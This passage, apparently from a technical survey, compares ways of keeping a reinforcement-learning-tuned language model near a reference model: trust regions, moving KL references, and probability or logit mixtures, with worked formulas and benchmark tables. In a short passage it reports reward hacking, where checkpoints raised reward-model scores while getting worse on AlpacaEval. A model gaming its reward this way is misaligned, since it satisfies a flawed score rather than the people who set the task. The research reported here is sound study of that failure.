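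With δ = 0.15, DPPO blocks further movement of the token that fell from 0.99 to 0.80 and lets the rare token rise. With δ = 0.2, the value used in four of the five large experiments, it blocks neither, because the common token has moved by only 0.19.

Qi and colleagues first tested stability. Large training systems generate answers with one program and compute gradients with another, and rounding makes the two assign slightly different probabilities even when the weights are identical. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 problems that it could already solve some of the time, so a stable method should approach 100% accuracy. Methods with no trust region collapsed as the mismatch between the programs grew, even at a very low learning rate, while DPPO came close to 100%.

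They then looked for the smallest restriction that would prevent the collapse. They only needed to block updates from wrong answers that had already lowered a token's probability by 0.5 or more, and these were at most 0.5% of all updates. A threshold of 0.8 was too loose. Their explanation is that pushing hard against a token to which the model assigns high probability damages the model's knowledge, which is plausible but goes beyond what the experiment measured.

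On competition mathematics, DPPO learned faster than GRPO and reached a higher final score in all five large experiments. Two later papers give scores for the same comparison. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives average scores for Qwen3-8B-Base on four mathematics competitions and, from separate runs, on four programming benchmarks. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which shares an author with the DPPO paper, gives average scores over three years of the AIME, an American mathematics competition.

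| Experiment | GRPO | DPPO | Best variant in the same paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues, mathematics, 8B | 27.7 | 39.0 | 41.5 |
| Cai and colleagues, programming, 8B | 52.4 | 53.8 | 59.7 |
| Mao and colleagues, mathematics, 1.7B | 27.9 | 28.2 | 31.9 |
| Mao and colleagues, mathematics, 8B | 24.0 | 28.9 | 31.1 |
| Mao and colleagues, mathematics, 30B | 38.2 | 49.2 | 54.8 |

DPPO's advantage over GRPO is consistent but ranges from 0.3 to 11 points. Part of the largest mathematics gain in Cai and colleagues' experiments may come from a looser upper limit. DAPO, which keeps PPO's ratio test but raises the upper limit, scored 34.6 on the same test, closing more than half of the gap between GRPO and DPPO. On programming, DAPO scored 54.3, slightly higher than DPPO. Cai and colleagues' own best variant weights a KL-based test by the token's old probability, which also gives rare tokens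 more room.

Another weakness is that a limit at each token permits a large change over a whole answer, since small changes accumulate and each early token affects everything after it. Mao and colleagues address this with a limit that is stricter near the beginning of an answer and tightens whenever the earlier tokens have used up a shared budget. In the 1.7-billion-parameter run, one token could change by 0.15 at the start, but once the running average of the changes passed 0.015, the limit on later tokens began to shrink. The method still limits change within one round of training, measured from the policy that wrote the answer.

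### Pulling the policy back

DPPO, like PPO, only switches gradients off. Yao and colleagues replace the switch with a smooth penalty, in a method they call Divergence Regularized Policy Optimization (DRPO). Each sampled token contributes

r × A − (|A|/2δ) × π_old × (r − 1)².

Differentiating this gives the ordinary policy gradient for the token, r × A × ∇ log π, multiplied by a weight. With d = |π − π_old|, the weight is 1 − d/δ when the update would move the token further from its old probability and 1 + d/δ when it would bring the token back. The weight on an outward update therefore falls steadily as d grows, reaches zero at d = δ and then turns negative, which reverses the update. With δ = 0.2, the token that fell from 0.99 to 0.80 would keep 5% of its outward gradient, and the rare token would keep 95%.

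| Method | What it tests | Weight on the token's policy gradient | Beyond the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ratio | 0 or 1 | Outward gradient removed |
| DPPO | Change in probability | 0 or 1 | Outward gradient removed |
| DRPO | Change in probability | Between 1 − 1/δ and 1 + 1/δ | Outward gradient reversed |

Because d never exceeds 1, DRPO's weight is bounded. With δ = 0.2, it stays between −4 and 6. An earlier method, Simple Policy Optimization, applied the same kind of penalty to the ratio, and its weight is unbounded in both directions.

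These bounds apply only to the weight, which multiplies r, so a single sampled token can still produce a very large gradient. With δ = 0.2, DPPO lets a token with a positive advantage rise from a probability of 0.0001 to 0.2001 before blocking it, and by then r is about 2,000. PPO would remove the gradient once r reached 1.2. The expected logit gradient is still bounded for both DPPO and DRPO, because averaging over the old policy's samples cancels the division by π_old. In their large experiments, Qi and colleagues capped r at 5.

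Yao and colleagues compared DRPO with GRPO, DPPO, Simple Policy Optimization and training with no trust region. DRPO matched or beat the best competing accuracy in all six combinations of model and numerical precision. Training with no trust region sometimes did well but got worse during three of the six runs, including one in which the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base fell from 0.25 to 0.17. DPPO's best threshold was 0.15 in one setting and 0.6 in another with lower precision, and at 0.6 it performed about as well as DRPO.

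It isn't clear that the reversal is responsible for DRPO's results. Yao and colleagues report using δ = 12.5 in their experiments, which would keep the weight between 0.92 and 1.08. No update could then reverse, and the penalty would change each gradient by at most 8%. Yet they attribute most of the improvement to correcting tokens that have crossed the boundary. The two statements are compatible only if 12.5 is a coefficient on some other scale, such as 1/δ, which would make δ 0.08 and allow reversals.

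### Speed and distance

Even a trust region that worked perfectly would not keep the policy near its starting point, because each round limits change relative to the policy at the end of the previous round. If a token's probability rises by a factor of 1.2 in each round, it is about 1,000 times its original value after 38 rounds. The next table shows how many rounds of data it takes to reach a given change if the token's probability moves to the limit every time.

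| Change in a token's probability | PPO, ratio between 0.8 and 1.2 | DPPO, δ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| From one in a million to one half | 72 rounds | 3 rounds |
| From 99% to 1% | 21 rounds | 5 rounds |
| From 10% to 0.1% | 21 rounds | 1 round |

A long run has far more rounds than this. DeepSeek's R1-Zero made 10,400 updates at 16 per batch, or 650 rounds. Over a whole run, the number of rounds, the learning rate and the reward limit how far the policy moves. The trust region matters only through how much movement it allows in each round.

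DPPO allows all three changes sooner than PPO does, and in the last row it provides no protection, because any token with an old probability below δ can fall to zero without moving by more than δ. That makes sense for stability, since little probability has moved, but it is a poor way to preserve behaviour. Many of the abilities that developers might want to keep depend on tokens that are unlikely at any given position.

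Conservative policy iteration can also drift far from its starting policy, even though each round has an exact floor on every action's probability. With w = 0.01, each round keeps at least 99% of the probability that the previous policy gave each action. The guaranteed share of the original probability falls to 37% after 100 rounds and 0.004% after 1,000. The floor would last only if each round mixed in the starting policy instead of the latest one.

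Replacing the limit with a KL penalty on each step doesn't keep the policy near its start either. For small changes, KL grows with the square of the distance, so splitting a move into ten equal steps reduces the penalty for each step about a hundredfold and the total about tenfold. With enough small steps, a policy can move as far as the reward favors with almost no total penalty.

### References that move

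Unlike a clip, a KL penalty can use a reference between the starting model and the latest policy. For example, R1-Zero's reference is periodically replaced, and Zhang and Ba's is a running average of the policy's weights.

Each reset lets a reward gap of g shift the log-odds between two answers by another g/β, by the earlier formula for the optimum under reverse KL. Suppose the reference is instead a running average that moves a fraction η of the way towards the policy, in log-odds, at each step. The policy stays g/β ahead of the reference, so the reference advances by ηg/β per step for as long as training lasts. In the long run, this is as fast as a full reset every 1/η steps.

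With β = 0.1 and a reward gap of 1, the log-odds between the two answers would shift as follows over 1,000 steps.

| Reference | Shift from the starting model |
|---|---|
| Starting model throughout | 10 |
| Reset after every 400 steps | 30 |
| Running average, η = 0.0025 | 35 |
| Running average, η = 0.01 | 110 |

Real policies shift far less than these figures because they don't reach the optimum, and averaging weights only approximates averaging log-odds. Even so, a moving reference lets the shift keep growing with the length of the run, while a fixed one puts a ceiling on it.

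That can be an advantage. In the reward-hacking experiment described earlier, resetting the reference worked better than weakening a penalty tied to the original one. Qi and colleagues' results suggest a similar advantage for stability, where even a slightly wrong reference can be harmful. Some open-source training code recalculates π_old with the program that computes gradients, instead of keeping the probabilities from the program that generated the answers. Both programs use the same weights, so their probabilities differ only by small numerical errors. When Qi and colleagues switched a stable DPPO run to the recalculated probabilities, changing nothing else, the mismatch grew and the run collapsed.

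The best reference for stability is therefore the exact policy that produced the data, while a reference that protects the original abilities has to stay fixed at the starting model. A trust region serves one of an anchor's three purposes, keeping optimisation stable. It also helps preserve old abilities indirectly, because a run that collapses loses them along with the new ones. But Qi, Yao, Cai, Mao and their colleagues tested their models on the kinds of task they had trained them for, so we can't tell from their scores whether other skills survived.

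A trust region also does little to discourage behaviour that exploits a faulty reward. Qi and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on scores from a reward model and tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0, where another model judges the answers. After 150 steps, DPPO had raised the win rate, adjusted for answer length, from 59.4% to 80.9%, compared with 77.1% for GRPO. By step 450, DPPO's score from the reward model had climbed from 51 to 70, while GRPO's had reached only 45. The trust region had kept training stable, but the later checkpoints did worse on AlpacaEval despite their higher rewards, which Qi and colleagues identify as reward hacking.

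Developers who want both stable updates and a policy that stays near the starting model can use a separate term for each, as the full GRPO objective does when its reference model stays frozen.

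## What does sampling from a mixture of the two models guarantee?

All the anchors so far act during training, and the trained policy then answers alone. A developer could instead sample answers from a mixture of the two models. For each prompt, a program picks the trained policy with probability w and the reference otherwise. The answers then follow the arithmetic mixture from the skewed penalties, m(y) = wπ(y) + (1 − w)π0(y).

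### The floor and the distance limit

Sampling from the trained policy π with probability w, and from the reference π0 otherwise, gives an answer y the probability m(y) = (1 − w)π0(y) + wπ(y). The term wπ(y) is never negative, so m(y) ≥ (1 − w)π0(y). Every answer therefore keeps at least a fraction 1 − w of its probability under the reference, and so does every set of answers, such as all correct solutions to a problem. If the reference solves a problem 80% of the time and w = 0.1, the mixture solves it at least 72% of the time, even if the trained policy never solves it.

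The second guarantee follows from subtracting π0(y) from both sides of the definition:

m(y) − π0(y) = w[π(y) − π0(y)].

The total variation distance between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. If the mixture gives the fine-tuned model weight w, its distance from the reference model is therefore w times the distance between the two models. Total variation is at most 1, so the probability of any output or set of outputs under the mixture differs from its probability under the reference by at most w.

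Neither proof relies on the reward, the training method or the prompt. In the earlier example with two equally likely behaviours, a mixture with w = 0.9 keeps the probability of the unrewarded one at 5% or more, however large the reward gap. Under a forward KL penalty, by contrast, the minimum probability shrinks as the gap grows.

Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Proposing Better Rollouts for On-Policy Distillation*, recommend the arithmetic mixture m = wπ + (1 − w)π0 when the aim is to cover every answer that either model can give. Among all distributions q, the mixture minimizes wKL(π‖q) + (1 − w)KL(π0‖q), and each of these divergences is infinite if q gives zero probability to an answer that the corresponding model can give. They also point out that the mixture limits importance weights, since π/m can't exceed 1/w and π0/m can't exceed 1/(1 − w). Answers sampled from the mixture can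 therefore be reweighted to represent either model without the very large weights that make forward KL hard to estimate.

### What the trained policy may still do

The distance limit controls how often the system departs from the reference, but not how strange or harmful the departures are. With probability w, the trained policy answers, and nothing restricts what it does. Suppose it always produces something that the reference produces once in a million answers. With w = 0.1, the mixture produces it in about one answer out of ten, 100,000 times as often as the reference does.

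The floor also preserves the reference's faults. If the reference gives a wrong answer 60% of the time, the mixture with w = 0.1 still gives it at least 54% of the time. The mixture also keeps only a fraction w of the gain from training. If the reference solves 40% of problems and the trained policy solves 70%, the mixture solves 43% with w = 0.1 and 67% with w = 0.9. But with w = 0.9, the floor is only a tenth of each reference probability. The choice between the two models doesn't depend on the prompt, so a developer can't have both a high floor and most of the gain.

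### One toss per answer or one per token

A program can also toss the coin before every token, so that either model can supply each one. Sampling from the weighted average of their next-token probabilities has the same effect. Each token still keeps at least 1 − w of its probability under the reference model, but these factors multiply, so an answer of T tokens is guaranteed to keep only (1 − w)^T of its reference probability. This is also the chance that the reference model supplied every token.

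| Answer length | Chance that every token comes from the reference, w = 0.1 | Largest w that keeps a 90% floor for the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 35% | 0.0105 |
| 100 tokens | 0.003% | 0.00105 |
| 1,000 tokens | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴% | 0.000105 |

The guarantee for whole answers therefore disappears at ordinary lengths. A long conversation loses it in the same way if the program tosses once per reply. With w = 0.1, the chance that the reference model writes all of 20 replies is 12%. To protect a whole conversation or task, the program has to toss only once, at the start.

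Researchers in imitation learning met this problem well before language models. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced DAgger, in which a learner acts, an expert labels the situations it reaches with the right action, and the learner trains on those labels. The expert can also take over at random steps. According to *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), this makes early runs safer while the learner is unreliable, and the expert then takes over less often. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proved that if the expert acts with probability e at each of T steps, the distribution of situations the mixture meets is within a total variation distance of Te from the distribution the learner would meet alone. Total variation never exceeds 1, so the bound gives no information once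 e is above 1/T, which is 1% for a run of 100 steps.

Ross and colleagues also tested a method that switched at random among several learned policies at every step of a racing game. After 20 rounds of training, its kart still fell off the track about twice per lap, which they attribute partly to the random choices. DAgger's single policy stopped falling off after 15 rounds.

The figures in the table are worst cases, and the bound is tighter when the two models give each token similar probabilities. If the models differ by a total variation of at most 0.02 at every token, mixing with w = 0.1 keeps the mixture within 0.002 of the reference at each token, and within 0.2 over 100 tokens. But this tighter bound depends on the two models already being close, and mixing does not keep them close.

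Mixing by token can also produce answers that neither model would write. For example, the reference might always solve an equation by factoring and the trained policy by completing the square, with each switching to its own method even when it continues a solution the other began. If w = 0.5, picking the model at random once per answer gives solutions that each use a single method, while picking again before each of two steps makes half the solutions start with one method and finish with the other.

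Mixing by token is also harder to run, because both models have to process every prefix, whereas mixing by answer needs only ordinary generation software. *Selective Expert Guidance for Effective and Diverse Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reduces this burden with speculative sampling, in which the policy being trained proposes a token that is accepted or replaced after a check. The paper proves that the resulting answers follow the product of the per-token mixtures exactly.

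The difference also matters when the mixture supplies training data. *MiniLLM* (Gu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) trained small models to imitate larger ones and found that the small models sometimes produced repeated phrases that the teacher scored highly. To suppress these, Gu and colleagues sampled every token from a mixture of 20% teacher and 80% small model. Correcting for the mixture requires weighting each prefix by the product of its per-token weights. Each per-token weight can be as high as 1/0.8, or 1.25, so after 100 tokens the product can reach about 5 billion. Gu and colleagues found the exact weights too noisy and approximated them with the current token's weight alone.

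Moeini and colleagues avoid the problem by choosing one model to generate each training answer. With the same shares, the weight for a prefix of any length is then at most 1.25. They also varied the shares while training a student model to use software tools, mixing it with a teacher that had read feedback on the student's earlier attempt. Drawing 32 of every 128 answers from this teacher gave the best score on the trained task, 55.9%, and left scores in four science subjects within 2.1 points of the untrained student's. A larger teacher share lowered all four science scores and didn't improve tool use. Adding more answers from a second model therefore doesn't necessarily preserve more of the student's original abilities, at least when the second model isn't the starting model.

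### ARMOR's case against the KL penalty

In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) use a mixture during training to prevent a decline they saw in models trained on mathematics, where scores on new problems started to fall while the reward kept rising. The reward and the tests both checked answers against known solutions, so a mismatch between the two can't explain the fall. The researchers argue that the policy settled on solution patterns that worked for the training problems but didn't generalise.

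They first tested whether a KL penalty would stop this. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO, took the checkpoint with the best 2024 AIME score (step 140), and continued training from it with a penalty, weighted by β, for diverging from that checkpoint. With no penalty, the score fell at once. With β at 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, it fell later. With β = 1.0 it didn't fall, but the model also stopped learning. After 100 further steps, larger values of β had reduced reverse KL drastically but forward KL much less. This means the policy rarely produced outputs that were unlikely under the checkpoint, but had stopped producing many of the outputs that the checkpoint did.

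Huang and her co-authors blame the direction of the penalty, but this explanation needs care because their main sweep used k3 in the loss, which on average follows forward KL. The high forward KL suggests that k3's rare, very large corrections seldom took effect. When they repeated the sweep with k2, which follows reverse KL, the validation scores showed the same pattern. The sweep also skipped the values between 0.1 and 1.0, one of which might have prevented the decline without stopping learning.

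The choice of reference also matters here. Performance deteriorated rapidly when the policy was tied to the original base model, so ARMOR also uses the best checkpoint as its reference. It protects what the policy could do at its peak and doesn't refer to the original model's abilities.

### Correct answers from the reference, and a mixed ratio

ARMOR makes two changes to DAPO. The first is to include a correct answer from the reference, called an anchor, in each group of 16 answers. The other 15 come from the current policy. To find an anchor, ARMOR samples four answers to each problem from the reference, which increases the computation needed to generate answers by about a quarter. It uses only correct anchors because training on the reference's wrong answers pushed the policy away from the reference and made training less stable.

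GRPO's formula for the advantage, which DAPO also uses, gives the anchor more weight on problems that the policy solves less often. If the policy solves a problem once in 15 attempts, the group has two correct answers, including the anchor, and the anchor's advantage is about +2.6. If the policy solves it 14 times, the anchor's advantage is about +0.26. But if all of the policy's own attempts fail, the training code discards the problem, so an anchor can't restore a skill that the policy has lost completely.

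The other change replaces the probability ratio in the clipping rule with a ratio of mixtures:

[wπ + (1 − w)π0] / [wπ_old + (1 − w)π0].

Huang and her co-authors set w to 0.9375 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 0.875 for Qwen3-8B-Base. The mixture exists only in this formula. After training, the policy generates answers on its own, so the floor of 1 − w doesn't apply to it.

The next table gives each score at the best checkpoint of ordinary training and after further training with ARMOR. QAE is a variant of DAPO that calculates advantages from a quantile of the group's rewards. GPQA is a set of hard science questions, and MMLU-Pro is a broad test of knowledge.

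| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, QAE | Qwen3-8B-Base, DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 37.1 → 43.0 | 39.8 → 41.6 | 37.0 → 48.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 15.2 → 18.1 | 16.0 → 16.2 | 28.1 → 34.5 |
| AMC | 69.4 → 76.1 | 73.5 → 76.6 | 71.7 → 80.4 |
| GPQA | 38.3 → 42.5 | 40.8 → 39.0 | 49.9 → 56.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | 43.9 → 46.0 | 43.3 → 42.2 | 65.6 → 68.9 |

The researchers chose every checkpoint by its score on AIME 2024, so the other rows are better evidence. Extra training alone is unlikely to explain the gains with DAPO. Two distillation methods that used the same checkpoint as a teacher averaged at most 41.1 and 46.4 in mathematics for the two base models, while ARMOR averaged 45.8 and 54.3. The share of mathematics problems solved at least once in 16 attempts rose by 1.6 to 1.8 points with DAPO and was unchanged with QAE.

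With QAE, the two general scores fell slightly. QAE gives about 80% of answers an advantage of zero, which often cancels the anchor, and forward KL from the reference was higher than with DAPO. This fits the idea that the anchors preserve general ability. But all these comparisons start from a checkpoint that reinforcement learning had already changed, so they don't show how much of the original model's ability survived.

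### Where the clipping limit moves

Setting the mixed ratio equal to the upper clipping limit, 1 + ε, and multiplying out gives

wπ + (1 − w)π0 = (1 + ε)[wπ_old + (1 − w)π0].

Solving for π gives

π = (1 + ε)π_old + ε × [(1 − w)/w] × π0.

The first term is the usual limit, and the second widens it in proportion to the token's probability under the reference. If a token had probability 0.01 under the old policy and 0.2 under the reference, with w = 0.8 and ε = 0.2, the usual upper limit is 0.012. The extra term is 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.01, so ARMOR's limit is 0.022.

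The lower limit moves down by the same amount, from 0.008 to −0.002. A probability can't be negative, so this limit has no effect, and a wrong answer containing this token can push its probability towards zero without triggering the clip. Huang and colleagues present this as a way to correct the reference's biases, but it also removes the lower limit for tokens that the reference used often and the policy has already made rare. With w = 0.9375, this happens when the reference's probability is at least 60 times the old policy's.

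The wider limits come with a weaker gradient. Differentiating the mixed ratio at the start of a round gives ∇ log π multiplied by

wπ_old / [wπ_old + (1 − w)π0],

where ordinary PPO has 1. In the worked case, this is 0.008/0.048, or one sixth. The token has six times as much room to rise, 0.012 instead of 0.002, but its gradient starts out a sixth as strong. The two factors are always reciprocals. Describing the mixture as permitting larger steps is therefore only half right: it lets such tokens go further within a round but pushes them more gently.

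### Which part does the work?

Huang and her co-authors removed each part in turn, using DAPO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and found that the anchors stabilised training while the mixed ratio raised the peak score. Without the anchors, the AIME 2024 score peaked above 40, compared with 37 for DAPO, and then collapsed with w at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Without the mixed ratio, training was stable but the score levelled off well below that of the full method. This was true with DAPO's usual ratio, with a fixed clipping interval widened to 1 ± ε/w, and with a standard correction for the anchor's origin.

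Some of the stability could come from training on easier problems rather than from the anchors themselves. When anchors are used, training also skips any problem that the reference model fails to solve in four attempts, so a problem it solves 10% of the time has only a 34% chance of being included on a given occasion. None of the ablations applies this filter without adding the anchors.

With Qwen2.5-Math-7B and DAPO, resetting the reference to the latest policy every 80, 120 or 160 steps gave higher peaks than never resetting it. ARMOR also recovered when started from step 200, after the decline had begun, but its peak was lower than when started from step 140.

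In the run with the largest gains, on Qwen3-8B-Base, the researchers reset the reference to the current policy after every step for the first 180 of 220 steps. This makes π0 = π_old, so the clipping limits reduce to 1 ± ε/w, which raises the upper one from 1.28 to 1.32, and the anchor is one more correct answer from the current policy. ARMOR therefore had no tie to an earlier model for most of this run. An older reference still mattered towards the end. Scores eventually fell when the reference was reset at every step throughout, while freezing it at step 110 or step 180 led to the same peak.

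### Do gains for the mixture carry over to the policy?

Huang and her co-authors argue that any improvement in the mixture's reward must be an improvement in the policy's, because the reference stays fixed within a step. If the mixture chooses one model per answer, this is correct. Write J for average reward. The reference contributes the same amount before and after the update, so it cancels:

J(m) − J(m_old) = w[J(π) − J(π_old)].

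The mixed ratio alone couldn't prevent collapse because nothing in the objective pulls the policy towards the reference. By the same equation, the mixture's reward is w times the policy's reward plus a constant, so maximising one is the same as maximising the other.

ARMOR's ratio, however, mixes the models at every token. The argument then fails because the reference can correctly finish an answer that the policy started. Suppose that a problem has two routes. On the safe route, each model finishes correctly 10% of the time. On the hard route, the reference always finishes correctly and the policy never does. The reference and the old policy always start on the safe route, but the new policy always starts on the hard one. If the mixture chooses the policy with probability w = 0.8 at each of the two steps, and the reference otherwise, its success rate rises from 10% to 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1,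 or 18%, even though the policy's own success rate falls from 10% to zero.

In practice, ARMOR takes each answer entirely from one model, so the data resemble a mixture of whole answers, except that the anchor is always correct. The ratio instead treats each token as a separate draw from a mixture. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) explains that a per-token ratio corrects for how likely each policy is to choose the current token, but not for how likely each is to produce the prefix, the tokens before it. The exact correction multiplies the ratios of all the tokens so far, and its variance grows with length. GRPO and DAPO also leave out the prefix correction, which matters less when each round changes the policy only slightly. The omission can matter more for ARMOR because an anchor can be much further from the current policy.

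Using the exact correction would weaken the anchors. If an anchor has become e¹⁰ times less likely under the policy than under the reference, the whole-answer version of the gradient factor above is about 0.0007 with w = 0.9375, so the policy would learn almost nothing from it. The per-token approximation gives anchors more influence than the stated objective justifies, which is a plausible source of their stabilising effect. The proof covers a mixture that ARMOR's ratio doesn't implement, so the evidence that ARMOR's gains carry over is the measured accuracy of the trained policies.

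## What does averaging logits or weights do?

The mixtures in the previous section average the two models' probabilities. A developer can instead average the models' logits, or average their weights to make a third network. In both cases, a setting w moves the result gradually from the reference policy to the trained one, but neither guarantees that a behaviour keeps any particular share of its probability under the reference.

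### From logits to a geometric mixture

A token's logit is the logarithm of its probability plus a constant that is the same for every token. Averaging two sets of logits therefore averages the log-probabilities, and the softmax turns the result into

g(a) = π(a)^w × π0(a)^(1 − w) / C,

where C is the sum of π(a)^w × π0(a)^(1 − w) over all tokens. This distribution is the geometric mixture. The log-odds between any two tokens are the weighted average of their log-odds under the two models.

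The next table compares the two kinds of mixture for one behaviour, with w = 0.5 and everything else counted as a single alternative.

| Probability under the reference | Probability under the trained policy | Arithmetic mixture | Geometric mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 5.05% | 1.04% |
| 10% | 0.0001% | 5.0% | 0.033% |
| 0.0001% | 50% | 25% | 0.10% |
| 0.0001% | 99.9999% | 50% | 50% |

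In the first three rows, a low probability from one model is enough to make the behaviour rare. *LAPO* (Gan and Zhu, 2026) compares this to a soft logical AND that lets the reference veto tokens. The reference can therefore keep a strange new behaviour rare, which it can't do in an arithmetic mixture. But the trained policy can suppress the reference's old behaviours in the same way. In the last row, the trained policy gives almost no probability to anything except the new behaviour, so the two effects cancel.

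C is never more than 1, so a behaviour keeps at least r^w of its old probability, where r = π/π0. If training made the behaviour 10,000 times rarer, the equal geometric mixture keeps at least 1% of that probability. That is more than the trained policy keeps, but the guaranteed share still goes to zero as r does. The equal arithmetic mixture keeps at least half, whatever r is.

### Two ways of staying close to both models

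As Chen and colleagues noted, the arithmetic mixture m is the distribution q that minimises

w KL(π‖q) + (1 − w) KL(π0‖q).

This follows from the terms that contain q, which add up to −Σ [wπ(y) + (1 − w)π0(y)] ln q(y) = −Σ m(y) ln q(y). Replacing m with another q therefore raises the sum by Σ m(y) ln[m(y)/q(y)]. This is KL(m‖q), which is never negative and is zero only when q = m.

The geometric mixture solves the same problem with the divergences reversed:

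w KL(q‖π) + (1 − w) KL(q‖π0) = KL(q‖g) − ln C.

The equation follows from collecting the logarithms on the left. Since C doesn't depend on q, the sum is smallest when q = g.

The first sum therefore grows most when q leaves out an output that either model produces, and the second grows most when q includes an output that either model almost never produces.

*Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* (Alami, Abubaker and colleagues, 2024) uses the second equation to show that, during training, penalising the KL divergence from both a recent policy and the starting model is the same as using one penalty with their geometric mixture as the reference. This changes the earlier calculation for moving references. Suppose β = 0.1, the reward gap is 1, and each round reaches its optimum. If the reference is the latest policy, the log-odds shift by another 10 every round. If the reference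 is an equal geometric mixture of the latest policy and the starting model, the total shift is 10 after the first round, 15 after the second and 17.5 after the third, and it never passes 20. In general, the limit is the reward gap divided by β(1 − w), where w is the latest policy's weight in the mixture, so the total shift stays bounded as long as the starting model keeps a fixed share.

*Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) tests a penalty of this kind. On three datasets, the paper reports higher rewards than other online methods at a given KL divergence. For its own method, though, the reported KL is the weighted combination of the two divergences, one of which measures the usually small distance to a recent policy. The comparison may therefore understate how far the model has moved from its start.

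### Changing the penalty after training

The optimum under a reverse KL penalty is the reference multiplied by exp(R/β) and rescaled. Substituting that optimum for π in the geometric mixture gives

g(y) ∝ π0(y)^(1 − w) × [π0(y) exp(R(y)/β)]^w = π0(y) × exp(wR(y)/β).

This is the optimum for a penalty strength of β/w. In the earlier 50–50 example with β = 0.1, training reduces the probability of the unrewarded behaviour to 0.0045%. Averaging the trained model's logits equally with the reference model's has the same effect as doubling β, and raises that probability to 0.67%. Averaging the two models' probabilities equally would raise it to 25%.

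*Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses this result to try out penalty strengths without retraining. Its method, DeRa, averages the two models' logits at every token. It also allows w above 1, which extrapolates beyond the trained policy and corresponds to a weaker penalty than the one used in training.

To test DeRa, they trained T5-Large, an older language model, to summarise Reddit posts with β = 0.1. They then compared DeRa at six settings, equivalent to values of β from 0.2 to 0.01, with models retrained at those values. A larger model judged summaries of 1,000 posts. DeRa and retraining generally agreed, and both showed that a penalty weaker than 0.1 would have worked better. They also measured how reliably each model gave the summary people preferred a higher probability than the rejected one. On this measure, the gap between DeRa and retraining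 grew as w rose above 1. In other tasks, large values of w made the text incoherent.

Liu and colleagues also used DeRa to choose a new β for Zephyr-7B, a chat model. Weighting the model equally with its starting model kept the score on a conversation benchmark close to its peak, so they retrained it with β doubled to 0.2. Its conversation score hardly changed, and it kept more of its starting model's ability in mathematics.

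### One token at a time

The equation for β/w is exact only for mixtures of whole answers. Sampling from such a mixture would require summing over every possible answer, so Liu and colleagues mix one token at a time, which gives a different distribution.

Suppose both models start with A half the time and B half the time. After A, they continue identically. After B, the trained policy continues with X 99% of the time and Y 1% of the time, while the reference does the opposite. In an equal geometric mixture of whole answers, each of the two answers that start with B has a weight of 0.5 × √(0.99 × 0.01), or about 0.05. The answers that start with A have a total weight of 0.5. After rescaling, 83% of answers start with A and 17% with B.

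With token-by-token mixing, half of the answers start with B, because the models agree about the first token and the program rescales the probabilities before it reaches the token where they disagree. A mixture of whole answers avoids openings that lead to disagreement later, which a token mixture can't do because it sets each token's probabilities without considering later tokens. DeRa is therefore least accurate as a substitute for retraining when an early token commits the answer to a continuation that only one of the two models would produce.

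### Training through averaged logits

DeRa mixes the models after training. Gan and Zhu's LAPO also uses the mixture to generate the training answers. It samples each token from the averaged logits and applies GRPO's clipped update to the mixture's probabilities. It updates only the trainable policy and has no KL penalty. The reference is a supervised fine-tuned (SFT) version of the model, while the trainable policy starts from the ordinary Qwen2.5-Instruct model.

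If the trainable logits can take any value, they can cancel the frozen reference's contribution, so the reference doesn't restrict where training can end up. For example, suppose the reference makes token A 1,000 times as likely as token B, a log-odds gap of 6.9. With equal weights, the mixture chooses B 99% of the time once the trainable policy's log-odds for B over A reach 16.1. Putting all the probability on the best answer still maximises the reward alone, so the reference mainly changes where training starts and which answers it samples along the way.

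Gan and Zhu recognise that growing logits can outweigh the reference. One version of LAPO adjusts the mixing weight after every step, based on how many of 100 validation problems the mixture solves but the trainable policy doesn't, and vice versa. If these counts suggest little benefit from mixing but the reference alone beats the trainable policy, LAPO switches entirely to the reference. This version performed about as well as one with a fixed weight of 0.5.

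LAPO was more accurate than GRPO at all three model sizes tested on MATH, on cn_k12, a set of school mathematics problems, and on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The gains in accuracy were 7% to 15% on MATH and 2% to 5% on the other two. GRPO started from the SFT model and used a single penalty strength, β = 0.01. LAPO also beat a version of GRPO with no penalty in a test on MATH with the 3B model.

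The comparison favours LAPO in one respect, because its answers come from the mixture, which has to run two networks for every token. Gan and Zhu suggest distilling the mixture into one network but report no experiment that does this. They do report results for each part of the mixture on its own, using 200 problems per dataset. A problem counts as solved only if the answer is correct and in the required format. The SFT reference used that format in at least 81.5% of its answers in every test, while the trainable policy's rate varied widely.

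| Dataset and size | Solved by the equal logit mixture | Solved by the trainable policy alone | Solved by the SFT reference | Trainable policy's answers in the required format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 1.5B | 67.5% | 53% | 39.5% | 63% |
| MATH, 3B | 79% | 76.5% | 59% | 90.5% |
| MATH, 7B | 89% | 88.5% | 68.5% | 94.5% |
| cn_k12, 1.5B | 43% | 21% | 27.5% | 28.5% |
| cn_k12, 3B | 57.5% | 56% | 37.5% | 78.5% |
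| cn_k12, 7B | 66% | 68.5% | 58.5% | 92.5% |
| MMLU, 1.5B | 42.5% | 44% | 40% | 94.5% |
| MMLU, 3B | 52.5% | 57.5% | 48% | 99% |
| MMLU, 7B | 68% | 71% | 64% | 98.5% |

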